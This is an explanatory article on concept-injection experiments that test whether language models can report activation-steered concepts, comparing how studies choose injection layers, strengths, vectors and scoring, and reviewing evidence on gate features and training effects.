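# How steering choices change the results of concept-injection introspection experiments

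## What is a concept-injection experiment, and what must the experimenter choose?

Concept injection tests whether a large language model can report on its own internal state. Researchers take a pattern of internal activity whose meaning they know, such as the pattern for "bread", and add it to the model's computation while the model answers questions about itself. They then check whether the answers reflect the added pattern. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) and ran it on nine of the company's Claude models. Others have since run versions of it on models with public parameters.

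Experimenters inject a concept because asking a model about its thoughts provides little evidence of what is happening inside it. Models learn from text in which people describe their own thinking, so a model can produce a plausible account of its thoughts whether or not anything inside it matches. If the experimenter has injected a concept, they can compare the account with a known fact. They can also leave the concept out and see whether the account changes.

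### The residual stream and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Gemma3-27B, an open Google model that appears often in this literature, has 62 layers. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. Later layers add what they compute, then a fixed matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine what the model is likely to write next. Here, an "activation" is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

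Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of possible activations. Activation steering exploits this. The experimenter picks a layer and replaces the activation *h* there with

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

where *v* is a vector that stands for the concept and *α* is a number that sets the strength. The remaining layers then run as usual on the altered stream. The ordinary effect is that the model starts talking about the concept. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a plain-language summary of Lindsey's work, recalls the company's "Golden Gate Claude" demonstration, in which a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge made a model bring up the bridge incessantly. Concept injection uses the same arithmetic. What differs is the question that the model has to answer while the vector is present.

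The vector has to come from somewhere, and for the systematic part of the study Lindsey used a simple recipe that later work has often borrowed. He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activation *a* at the last token before its reply. He did the same for 100 unrelated baseline words (desks, honey, justice and so on) and subtracted their average:

*v*(bread) = *a*("Tell me about bread") − mean of *a*("Tell me about *b*") over the 100 baseline words *b*

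All of these prompts put the model in much the same position, about to answer a request for information. The subtraction removes what they share and ideally leaves whatever is particular to bread. Lindsey made 50 of these single-word vectors for the main experiment, from words like "dust", "poetry" and "volcanoes". He acknowledges that a vector may also carry meanings for the model other than the intended one. Concept vectors can be built in other ways, such as the contrast between two prompts that he used for his first illustrative examples.

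### One trial, from prompt to grade

In the prompt for Lindsey's main experiment, the speaker says they are an interpretability researcher (someone who studies the internals of neural networks) and can inject "thoughts" into the model's "mind". The speaker explains that half of the trials will contain a thought about a specific word and the other half are controls, then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"

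On an injected trial, the software adds the vector at the chosen layer, from the blank line just before "Trial 1" through the last token of the model's reply. On a control trial, it adds nothing. The prompt text is the same in both, so the model can't tell from the text which kind of trial it is in.

The replies vary. With the vector for "constellations", Claude Opus 4.1 answered yes and described a sudden awareness of constellations, naming Orion and the Big Dipper. With "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The steering clearly worked, since the model mentioned the ocean unprompted, but the model denied detecting it. With a vector for "amphitheaters" in a late layer, the model first denied an injection, then wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes.

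Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to notice an injected thought, named the right concept or something close to it, and made the claim before or while first mentioning the concept. The "constellations" reply passes. The "ocean" reply fails because it doesn't claim to notice an injected thought, and the "amphitheaters" reply fails because it mentions the concept before making the claim.

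The form of the question also matters. Lindsey imagines an experimenter steering a model towards the word "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" because of the question, then say "love" because of the steering. Its answer would be correct even if it had not noticed the state first. It is harder for a model to answer correctly in this way when asked whether there is an injected thought at all, since steering towards "love" does not in itself steer it towards "yes". Lindsey therefore considers successes on a bare "What are you thinking about?" prompt less impressive and reports them separately.

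### Detection, identification, introspection and false positives

The grades yield several rates, and studies do not always put the same one in the headline:

- The detection rate is the share of injected trials in which the model says that it notices an injection.
- The identification rate is the share of injected trials in which the model names the right concept. In "forced" identification, the experimenters write the opening of the reply themselves ("Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about") and let the model finish it.
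- The introspection rate is the share of injected trials in which the model does both, claiming detection and naming the right concept.
- The false positive rate is the share of control trials in which the model claims to notice an injection.

A detection rate can't be interpreted without a false positive rate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which studies how the behaviour arises inside open models, tested the base version of Gemma3-27B, which has been trained to predict text but not to be an assistant. The model claimed an injection in roughly 40% of injected trials and 42.3% of control trials, so it claimed one about as often whether or not anything had been injected. Lindsey found much the same in Claude base models, none of which scored above zero after he subtracted false positives.

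The detection rate can also be much higher than the introspection rate on the same trials, so the result depends on which one is reported. At a strength of 2, the assistant version of Gemma3-27B claimed an injection in 10.8% of injected trials, but it both claimed one and named the right concept in only 4.6%. The gap was larger when Lindsey dropped the explanation of the experiment and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but only two of those 50 replies (4%) gave any sign of the injected concept.

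Identification is the least surprising of these abilities. If an experimenter adds a "bread" direction near the end of the network, we would expect the model to output the word "bread". Detection seems to need something more, because the model's answer has to depend on whether its internal state fits the rest of the context. Both Lindsey and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* treat detection as the ability that needs explaining, and the latter traces detection and identification to largely separate machinery in different layers. A model's detection rate is therefore a poor estimate of its identification rate, and vice versa.

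### What Lindsey found in Claude

At the best combination of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of injected trials, and the other models succeeded less often. This is an introspection rate as defined above, with the added conditions on coherence and on the order of claim and concept. The production models (the versions that Anthropic offers to the public) had no false positives in 100 control trials. Some unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, claimed injections on control trials at high rates.

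These samples are small. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, so 20% is about ten successes, and zero false positives in 100 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The difference between the two figures is nevertheless too large to attribute to chance in any single comparison. Lindsey also stresses that failure was the typical outcome.

In the successful trials, the model claimed an injection before it had written the concept or anything close to it, so it could not have inferred the injection from rereading its own output, the way Golden Gate Claude seems to have. Lindsey took this to mean that whatever led to the claim must have happened in the model's activations.

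That argument doesn't rule out the possibility that the vectors simply make the model more likely to say "yes". To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not answer "yes" more often. In case the model was claiming detection only so that it could mention the injected concept, he also tried a prompt that invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. The result of the first control may not hold for other models. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Victor Godet found that steering Mistral-22B moved its answers towards "yes" about equally for the introspection question and for control questions such as whether 1+1=3, although he later found above-chance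 detection using a task without a yes-or-no answer.

As of October 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published the same test for any Claude model later than Opus 4.1. Anthropic noted in its October 2025 summary that the work did not cover Sonnet 4.5. The closest experiment since then is by Gurnee and colleagues, who worked mainly with Sonnet 4.5 and adapted the "injected thought" prompt. They appear to have written the claim of detection into the model's reply and then looked at which concept followed. With no injection, the most likely completion was "elephant". When they added a vector for another word across the user's message, the model named that word in the majority of trials. This tests forced identification, so it gives no detection rate to compare with the 20%. It is not publicly known whether newer Claude models detect injections more often.

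### The choices, and who gets to vary them

Anthropic does not release the parameters of its Claude models, so outsiders can send text and read the reply but cannot add a vector partway through the network. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, and these models have made much larger sweeps possible. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports 61,575 injected trials on a Qwen model and 26,272 on a Llama model in its first two experiments. *Introspection or entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests seven depths and five strengths on each of its models. Some developers also publish snapshots from successive stages of training, which let researchers study when the ability appears.

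Outside researchers have also changed Lindsey's procedure. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek, Douglas and colleagues built their vectors differently and switched the steering off before Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote its answer. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) sets out an injection rule that looks the same as Lindsey's but first rescales the vector. The table lists the five choices every experimenter must make and, for each, gives one departure from Lindsey's protocol or one counterpart to it.

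| Choice | Lindsey's protocol | Another study |
|---|---|---|
| Injection layer | The same layer that supplied the vector; the best one lies about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1 | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*: layer 37 of 62 in Gemma3-27B |
| Injection strength | *α* of 1, 2, 4 or 8, with 2 and 4 about equally good | *Detecting the Disturbance*: *α* multiplies a vector of length 1 |
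| Concept vector | One word's activation minus the mean over 100 others | *Latent Introspection*: the main axis of difference between paired prompts with and without the concept |
| Tokens covered | From just before "Trial 1" to the end of the reply | *Latent Introspection*: earlier text only, with no steering during the reply |
| Scoring | An incoherent reply counts as a failure | *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*: garbled, off-topic and hallucinated replies drop out of the total |

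The experimenter must also choose the wording of the prompt, which is separate from the steering itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares seven versions on Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. Lindsey's original wording, a version with the option to discuss any concept, and a version that urged caution all gave moderate detection with no false positives. A version that didn't mention injection and one that hinted at what an injection might be like both gave less detection and more false positives.

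The choices in the table are not independent. Lindsey computes the vector at the layer where he injects it, so changing the layer also changes the vector. A peak in the results two thirds of the way through the model could therefore mean that concepts are represented most clearly there, or that later layers respond well to a disturbance at that point. Lindsey notes that his layer results reflect both factors.

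## What does an injection strength of 4 mean?

Different papers report injection strength on different scales. In the steering rule *h′* = *h* + *αv*, the strength *α* is the number of copies of the concept vector *v* that the experimenter adds to the activation *h*. How much this changes the activation depends on the lengths of *v* and *h*. The length of a vector, written ‖*v*‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Some researchers add the concept vector as it comes out of the subtraction, and others rescale it first.

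### Four conventions

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* both multiply the raw difference vector by *α*. Adding one copy of the "bread" vector to the mean activation over the baseline words gives exactly the activation for "bread". A strength of 1 therefore adds as much "bread" as the prompt about bread produces, and a strength of 4 adds four times as much.

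Lindsey's strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 probably also multiply vectors that haven't been rescaled. He is a co-author of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which uses his recipe to compute its vectors and adds them without rescaling. The shared recipe alone isn't conclusive, because studies that rescale their vectors also cite it.

*Detecting the Disturbance* first scales each concept vector to length 1, then multiplies it by the strength *α*. A strength of 4 therefore adds a vector of length 4, whatever the concept.

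In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) show a model ten labelled tokens, inject a concept at one of them, and ask the model to name the position or answer "none". They also scale the concept vector to length 1, but then multiply it by the strength *α* and by the length of the activation at the chosen token. With this rule, a strength of 4 means adding a vector four times as long as the activation.

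*Latent Introspection* steers many layers at once, applying a strength of 20 at each of layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which makes 22 pushes. Its vectors are principal components, which normally have length 1. If these do, each push has length 20. With no changes by the model, the pushes would add up to a length of 440 if they all pointed the same way, or about 94 if they were all at right angles to one another. But the model processes each push before the next is added, so no single number describes the dose.

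Two of these studies steer Llama-3.1-8B at layer 0 and report similar strengths, but they measure strength differently. *Detecting the Disturbance* uses the length of the added vector and tests strengths up to 5 on its yes-or-no question. Zou and colleagues use a multiple of the activation's length and settle on a strength of 6 for their task. A strength of 5 in the first study equals a strength of 6 in the second only if the activation's length is about 0.83.

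*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* does not use *α* only for injection strength, the number of copies of a concept vector that the experimenters add. Elsewhere in the paper, an *α* of 1.15 marks a point on the line from the average undetected vector to the average detected one.

### Relative strength

A common scale needs to compare the push with the activation it changes. The relative strength is the length of the one divided by the length of the other:

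*r* = *α*‖*v*‖ / ‖*h*‖

For a vector of length 1 this becomes *α*/‖*h*‖, and under the rule of Zou and colleagues it is simply *α*.

The ratio matters because a transformer normalises the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard length, before each attention block and each feed-forward block. Attention blocks move information between token positions, and feed-forward blocks work on each position separately. Because of the rescaling, both respond to the stream's direction and not its original length. Adding a concept vector makes the stream longer, and normalisation then shrinks the whole stream, including what was there before the injection.

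The size of this effect follows from Pythagoras. Suppose the push is at right angles to the activation. The two form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the new activation is the long side:

‖*h′*‖ = √(‖*h*‖² + *r*²‖*h*‖²) = ‖*h*‖√(1 + *r*²)

The direction turns by an angle whose tangent is *r*. Once normalisation has brought the stream back to its standard length, the original content keeps 1/√(1 + *r*²) of its former size, and the concept takes up *r*/√(1 + *r*²) of the standard length. (The squares of these two shares add up to 1, not the shares themselves.)

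| Relative strength *r* | Direction turns by | Original content keeps | Concept's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 63° | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 76° | 0.24 | 0.97 |

Above *r* = 1, increasing the strength adds little more of the concept and mostly removes the original content. Raising *r* from 2 to 4 increases the concept's share by less than a tenth but cuts the original content almost in half. That content includes the model's representation of the question it should answer, which is one reason to expect an upper limit on useful strengths.

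Zou and colleagues chose settings well past this point: 3 at layer 3 of Qwen3-4B, 5 at layer 0 of Gemma-3-12B and 6 at layer 0 of Llama-3.1-8B. At the injected token, the original content keeps about 32%, 20% and 16% of its size, respectively. Their task can tolerate this better than Lindsey's because they overwrite only one token of the prompt and score only which allowed answer the model ranks highest. The model never has to write a coherent sentence while the vector is present.

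The right angle between push and activation is an approximation. If the cosine of the angle is *c*, the original content keeps 1/√(1 + 2*rc* + *r*²). At *r* = 1, that is 0.62 for a cosine of 0.3 and 0.85 for a cosine of −0.3, compared with 0.71 at a right angle. Two random directions in Gemma3-27B's 5,376-dimensional space would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, but concept vectors are not random. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the cosines between pairs of them average 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.28, about twenty times what chance would give. A concept vector could have a cosine of similar size with the activation, either positive or negative.

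*r* has two further limits. First, after rescaling the stream, the normalisation step multiplies each entry by a learned weight. If a few very large entries make up most of ‖*h*‖ and their weights are small, *r* will understate how much of the next block's input comes from the push. Second, *r* describes only the moment of injection. *Detecting the Disturbance* followed a push through the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the stream turned back towards its undisturbed direction. Dilution would cause some of this, because later layers add their own output to the stream. But the part of the disturbance along the injected vector also shrank in absolute terms, so dilution can't be the whole explanation.

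### A worked example: Gemma3-27B

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that its 500 concept vectors at layer 37 of Gemma3-27B have a mean length of 4,664 and a standard deviation of 982. The paper's usual strength of 4 multiplies each vector's length by 4, so the average injected vector has a length of 18,656. Within one standard deviation of the mean, injected lengths range from about 14,700 to about 22,600.

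The table shows what a reported strength of 4 would mean if each team had used its own rule to inject this average vector at layer 37.

| Rule | Used in | Length of the push | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vector × *α* | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* | 18,656 | 18,656/‖*h*‖ |
| Vector of length 1 × *α* | *Detecting the Disturbance* | 4 | 4/‖*h*‖ |
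| Vector of length 1 × *α* × ‖*h*‖ | Zou and colleagues | 4‖*h*‖ | 4 |
| One strength at many layers | *Latent Introspection* | 4 at each layer, if the vectors have length 1 | Differs from layer to layer |

The first two rows differ by a factor of 4,664. An injected vector of length 4 would be less than a thousandth as long as the raw vector at a strength of 1, and it would almost certainly have no visible effect. To reproduce the paper's setting with vectors of length 1, an experimenter would have to set *α* to nearly 19,000.

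To turn these lengths into relative strengths, we also need the length of Gemma's activations at layer 37. No figures for it appear to have been published, so the activation lengths used here are hypothetical. If a typical activation were 10,000 long, a strength of 4 would give the average vector an *r* of 1.87, and the original content would keep 0.47 of its size. At 20,000, *r* would be 0.93 and the content would keep 0.73. At 40,000, *r* would be 0.47 and the content would keep 0.91. The same published setting could therefore mean that the injection overwhelms the original content or that it leaves most of it intact. We could tell which if the paper reported the typical activation length at the injection layer.

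### Why one strength gives different pushes

**Layers.** Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so the activation vector gets longer unless the new output cancels some of the old. If every block added a vector of the same length at right angles to the sum so far, the length would grow with the square root of the number of blocks. It would grow faster if the added vectors tended to point the same way. Activations in models of this type usually get longer with depth, but the concept-injection papers do not appear to report by how much.

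For a vector of length 1, a fixed *α* therefore gives a weaker push at deeper layers. If the activation had length 5 at an early layer and 25 at a late one (again hypothetical figures), a strength of 5 would give an *r* of 1 at the first and 0.2 at the second. *Detecting the Disturbance* may have this problem, because it applies the same strengths at every layer it tests. When the researchers injected a vector into one of ten sentences at layer 2 with a strength of 5, Llama-3.1-8B picked the right sentence 88% of the time. From layer 11 on, it did no better than chance at any strength up to 20. A strength of 20 at layer 11 is at least as large a relative push as 5 at layer 2, unless the activation has grown more than fourfold in between. The researchers' explanation is that a late injection leaves too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. They may well be right, but we would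 need the activation lengths to rule out a weaker push as the cause.

Raw vectors are less exposed to this. Each one is normally a difference between two activations from the injection layer. If all activations there are twice as long as at an earlier layer and otherwise similar, the difference is twice as long too, and *r* stays the same. More precisely, suppose the activation for "bread", the baseline mean and the activation being steered all have about the same length, and let *s* be the cosine between the first two. Then

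*r* = *α*√(2(1 − *s*))

At a strength of 4, an *s* of 0.9 gives an *r* of 1.8, while an *s* of 0.99 gives 0.57. The relative push now varies from layer to layer only with how sharply the model separates "bread" from other words at each layer. This no longer holds if an experimenter computes the vector at one layer and injects it at another.

With raw vectors, the push also differs from one concept to the next. In Gemma3-27B, a vector one standard deviation longer than average gives a push 53% longer than a vector one standard deviation shorter than average, at the same *α*. Rescaling every vector to length 1 removes this difference, but the experiment then tests how the model responds to equally large pushes in different directions, rather than to four times the usual amount of each concept. Both tests are reasonable, and in Gemma the length of a vector is a poor guide to whether the model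 detects it.

The same rule can also need different strengths in different models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* used raw vectors in both of its models. It tested strengths from 3.5 to 6 in Qwen3-235B and from 3 to 11 in Llama 3.1 405B. For Llama, it kept only 7 to 10 after requiring a minimum of coherent replies at every layer and a peak detection rate of at least 25%. *Latent Introspection* steered layers 26 to 53 in two 80-layer models, using a strength of 2.5 in Llama-3.3-70B and 10 in Qwen2.5-72B.

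We can't tell from the printed strengths in the first pair whether Llama is half as sensitive to injection as Qwen. If the cosine *s* were 0.95 in Qwen and 0.9875 in Llama, a strength of 4 in Qwen and a strength of 8 in Llama would both give an *r* of about 1.26, so the two models would receive the same relative push. The cosines could instead be similar, in which case Llama would need a larger push.

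## Why does detection work only within a limited range of strengths?

Whatever scale a study uses, raising the injection strength tends to change the model's replies in the same order. A weak injection has no visible effect, and the model denies that anything is there. A somewhat stronger one starts to affect the wording, but the model still denies any injection. At higher strengths the model sometimes reports an injection and names the concept, and beyond that its replies stop making sense. Detection therefore works only within a range of strengths, where the injection is strong enough for the model to report but weak enough to keep its reply coherent. The lower and upper limits of this range probably have different causes.

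### From denial to garbled text

At low strengths, Claude Opus 4.1 typically just denies noticing an injected concept. Lindsey says we could read these injections as falling below a threshold, too weak for the model to plausibly notice. But the model also misses some concepts at strengths that are sufficient for others, and he regards those misses as more genuine failures of introspection.

In the "ocean" reply, which shows the next stage, the model denied an injection and then called the ocean calm. Lindsey allows that the model may have detected the injection but that something else, such as an impulse to refuse, masked the detection.

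*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives subtler examples from Gemma3-27B. With the vector for "irony", the model denied an injected thought, then said it felt "a bit like a character in a philosophical joke". With "mirrors", it denied one, then discussed the limits of self-perception. Gemma reported neither concept in any of 100 trials at a strength of 4, the model's best strength overall. A strength that is enough for one concept can therefore be too low for another.

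At high strengths, the injected concept takes over Opus 4.1's responses, an effect Lindsey calls "brain damage". With "dust", the model described something it could not have seen, writing "There's a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust". With "vegetables", it wrote as if it were not an AI, saying "fruits and vegetables are good for me". With "poetry", it talked about poetry instead of answering the question. At still higher strengths, it often produced garbled text.

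This breakdown also occurs with questions unrelated to introspection. In Lindsey's control test with yes-or-no questions, high strengths produced incoherent replies that were neither yes nor no, but a strength of 2 did not. The injected concept appeared in more replies as the strength rose, even at strengths where the model could no longer answer a simple factual question.

Lindsey tested the two requirements separately in another experiment. He injected a word's vector over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, at strengths from 1 to 16. In one version of the prompt, he asked Opus 4.1 which word it thought about while reading the sentence, which it can answer correctly only if the injection has an effect. In the other, he asked it to repeat the sentence, which it can do only if the original content survives. The model could do both at intermediate strengths, within a certain band of layers.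 It didn't have to say it had detected an injection in either version, so the limited range doesn't come only from the wording of the yes-or-no question.

### Which strengths worked

The table gives the results of four strength sweeps. The same number can mean a different relative push in each model.

| Model | Strengths tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 2 and 4 about equally good, with success in about 20% of injected trials |
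| Gemma3-27B, layer 37 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Detection rate of 10.8% at 2 and about 38% at 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5, 6 | Researchers kept all five |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 to 11 in steps of 1 | Researchers kept 7 to 10 |

Lindsey reports that the best strength varied from one concept to another. We can't determine from his data whether a strength of 2 or 4 is better overall. With 50 trials per setting, a success rate of 20% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. The success rates at two strengths would have to differ by about 16 points for us to be reasonably confident that the difference was real.

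The result for Gemma is clearer because *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses many more trials. Doubling the strength from 2 to 4 multiplied the detection rate by about 3.5. At a strength of 4, however, the rate varied widely across concepts. Of the 500 concepts, the model detected 55 in at least 90% of trials and 63 in none.

For Qwen and Llama, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports coherence as well as detection. A reply counts as coherent if it makes sense as an answer about mental states, including one that denies having any. Coherence fell in both models as the strength rose, and the fall depended on the layer:

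- Qwen stayed highly coherent at low to moderate strengths in the early and middle layers. Its coherence dipped sharply for injections at layers 65 to 75, and it collapsed at a strength of 6 from layer 80 on.
- Llama needed higher strengths before it reported injections. At strengths of 7 to 10, its coherence dropped sharply in the late layers, and at 11 it collapsed almost completely.

Llama's strengths of 3 to 6 failed the researchers' test for detection. Their test for coherence required only 5% of replies to be coherent at each layer, and the reported detection rates exclude the incoherent replies. At strengths of 7 to 10, Llama can therefore still give some coherent replies at every layer, but it may not usually do so.

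A coherent reply can also be unreliable. When the researchers told Qwen that they might have given it the sensation of hands, it said it could feel them in 29% of trials at layer 30 and a strength of 6, the highest strength they tested. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often at the same setting, so a general willingness to accept strange claims doesn't explain all of its detections. But it could explain some of them, and a measure of coherence would not reveal that.

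### How narrow is the range?

Sweeps that double the strength at each step can't precisely measure how wide the usable range is. Suppose that for Opus 4.1, strengths of 2 and 4 work, but 1 is too weak and 8 is too strong. The lower limit is then between 1 and 2, and the upper limit is between 4 and 8. The highest usable strength could be only twice the lowest, or almost eight times the lowest.

The sweep of Llama in steps of 1 gives a better estimate. By the researchers' criteria, 6 is too weak and 11 is too strong. The lower limit is between 6 and 7 and the upper limit is between 10 and 11, so the highest usable strength is between 1.4 and 1.8 times the lowest. A sweep that doubles the strength at each step could miss this range. Testing 1, 2, 4 and 8 would find it only at 8, and testing 3, 6 and 12 would miss it. Someone who tested only 3, 6 and 12 might conclude that Llama can't detect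 injections.

The coherence requirement applies to every layer, so the worst layer can determine which strengths pass. This estimate may therefore understate the range at layers where Llama stays coherent at higher strengths. For Qwen, all five strengths passed, so the sweep didn't reach either limit and shows only that the highest usable strength is at least 1.7 times the lowest.

There is also a difference between the range for a single concept and the range for an average over many. If the best strength varies between concepts, the average will be lower and more spread out than the result for any one of them. As an illustration, suppose that a model detects each concept every time within its own range, never detects it outside that range, and that the top of each range is 1.5 times the bottom. Suppose also that the bottoms of these ranges are spread evenly, on a scale of ratios, between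 1 and 8. At any one strength well inside that span, the model would detect

ln(1.5) / ln(8) ≈ 0.195

or about 20% of the concepts, even though it could detect every concept at some strength. Claude's 20% could in principle arise in this way. It could also arise if the model detected every concept in one trial out of five. The results for Gemma suggest something in between, since some concepts are close to all or nothing at a strength of 4 but most are not. Measuring each concept separately at many closely spaced strengths would show how much of the failure comes from using the same strength for all of them.

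### How a stronger injection overrides the default "No"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* proposes an explanation for the lower limit, based on experiments on the internals of Gemma3-27B. The researchers used transcoders, which are separate networks trained to reproduce the output of a model's feed-forward blocks as a sum of recurring parts, called features. How active a feature is varies from token to token. Researchers can often tell what kind of text activates a feature, and they can change its activity to see how this affects the answer.

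The proposed process has four steps:

1. The experimenter adds a concept vector at layer 37.
2. In the layers just after the injection, many "evidence carrier" features become more active as the strength rises.
3. These features suppress "gate" features in layers 45 to 61.
4. The gate features normally push the model towards answering "No". When they are less active, the model can answer "Yes".

To find the gates, the researchers calculated how far each feature pushed the model towards "Yes" or "No" and selected the 200 with the strongest push towards "No". The top gate is in layer 45. In ordinary text, it is active on words that come before or form part of an emphatic "no", as in "say no" or "a resounding NO".

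This gate is most active when there is no injection. Its activity falls as the experimenter adds or subtracts more of a concept vector, so a graph of activity against strength looks like an upside-down V. Across the tested concepts, the correlation between the gate's activity and the size of the injection was −0.85. Two other leading gates showed the same pattern, with correlations of −0.62 and −0.87.

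The researchers then tested whether the gates affect the answer by resetting them to the activity they would have had without an injection. This usually means turning the gates back up, although the researchers call it "ablation", a term that often means switching a feature off. As they reset more of the leading gates, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The test used 100 concepts with ten trials each.

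They also did the reverse. In trials without an injection, they set the gates to the activity recorded in injected trials. Gemma then claimed to detect an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials, compared with none normally. This is strong evidence that the gates help decide the answer. But they are not the whole mechanism, because 25.1% is well below the detection rate with a real injection, and some detection remained in the first test.

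The gates affect whether Gemma claims to detect an injection more than they affect its access to the concept. Resetting them lowered the forced identification rate only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Resetting the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "Yes" made no meaningful difference to detection. Gemma seems to answer "Yes" mainly because the injection weakens its default "No".

A single feature of this kind can't produce an upside-down V. The researchers therefore looked for earlier features, called evidence carriers, whose activity rises steadily with the injection and whose output suppresses the gates. If different evidence carriers respond to different directions, together they can register many kinds of injection. Some respond to a specific subject, such as geological terms (active for "granite") or astronomy (active for "constellations"). Others respond to more general things, such as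 interjections and informal changes of topic.

There are hundreds of thousands of these features, and each has little effect alone. Resetting 441,000 of them lowered the detection rate from 38.6% to 13.8%, and resetting fewer than 200 gates lowered it as much. Setting all of these features to their activity from injected trials, without injecting a concept, made the model claim detection in only about 10.5% of trials.

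To test the link between the two groups, the researchers reset the evidence carriers that feed into the leading gate, using six example concepts at a strength of 4. The gate's activity roughly doubled, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Resetting features only weakly connected to the gate barely changed its activity.

The evidence carriers seem to account for much of the gate's suppression, though dilution may contribute. Normalisation dilutes the original content when the push is large, so if the gate responds to the content of the question, dilution alone should lower its activity and produce part of the upside-down V. But resetting the carriers doubles the gate's activity, even though the injected vector stays in the stream and the dilution remains.

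### Why weak injections fail

On this account, a weak injection activates the evidence carriers too weakly for them to suppress the gates, so the model gives its default answer. The same can happen at a higher strength if the concept has little effect on the gates. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the leading gate stayed more active for concepts that Gemma rarely detected, such as "monuments", than for those it often detected, such as "trees". However, the gate's activity correlates only weakly with detection across concepts (−0.23).

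Another experiment in the paper suggests that detection has a threshold. The researchers built a series of vectors running from the average undetected concept to the average detected one and beyond. The detection rate followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at first and then rising steeply, and reached 50% slightly past the average detected concept. These vectors differ in direction as well as length, so the experiment doesn't test strength alone, but a threshold would explain why a modest change in strength can have a large effect.

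An injection can affect a model's internal processing even when the model denies detecting it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* examines trials in which Qwen and Llama answered coherently but said they detected nothing. The researchers applied each model's final output step to its middle layers, which gives a rough idea of the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. In these layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. Later layers reduced this ratio. For unrelated questions whose answer was no, injection lowered the ratio instead.

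We would expect this if the late layers of Qwen and Llama also suppress a signal that is present earlier, though it doesn't show that they have the same gates as Gemma. It also makes the "ocean" type of reply less puzzling, because the injection can influence both the wording and the intermediate answer without changing the final answer.

### Why strong injections fail

Detection probably fails at high strengths because the model can no longer give a coherent answer of any kind, as we would expect if strong steering displaces its representation of the question. The gates can't explain this upper limit. Their activity stays low at high strengths, so if nothing else changed, the model should keep claiming detection.

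Two results support this explanation. On Lindsey's control questions, high strengths also disrupted answers unrelated to introspection. Zou and colleagues could use a high relative strength in a task that required no written answer. The upper limit seems to depend partly on how much the model has to do while the vector is affecting it.

Scoring also contributes to the fall. Under the grading instructions for Gemma's replies, an incoherent reply counts as "No" even if it contains something like a claim of detection, so the measured detection rate must fall when coherence collapses, whatever the gates are doing. Testing the explanation directly would require measuring the gates' activity and the coherence of the replies on the same trials, at strengths above the usable range.

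### How training changes the range

Some models have no usable range. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the base version of Gemma reported an injection about as often on control trials as on injected trials, and raising the strength from 1 to 4 made almost no difference. The leading gate's upside-down V was also much weaker in this version, which suggests that later training develops the gate mechanism.

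To find the training stage at which this happens, the researchers tested published snapshots of OLMo-3.1-32B, another open model. The base model and the next version, trained to imitate example answers, both had many false positives. At layer 25 and a strength of 4, the second version claimed an injection 11.5 percentage points less often on injected trials than on control trials. The next stage was direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. After that stage, false positives fell to about zero, and detection was 9.8 points above the false positive rate.

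Detection seems to depend on the comparison between better and worse answers. When the researchers gave the second version a short round of preference training themselves, the difference between its detection and false positive rates rose to 14.4 points. When they randomly swapped which answer in each pair counted as better, the difference was only 0.6 points, indistinguishable from zero. Neither set of training data was designed to teach the model about injected thoughts.

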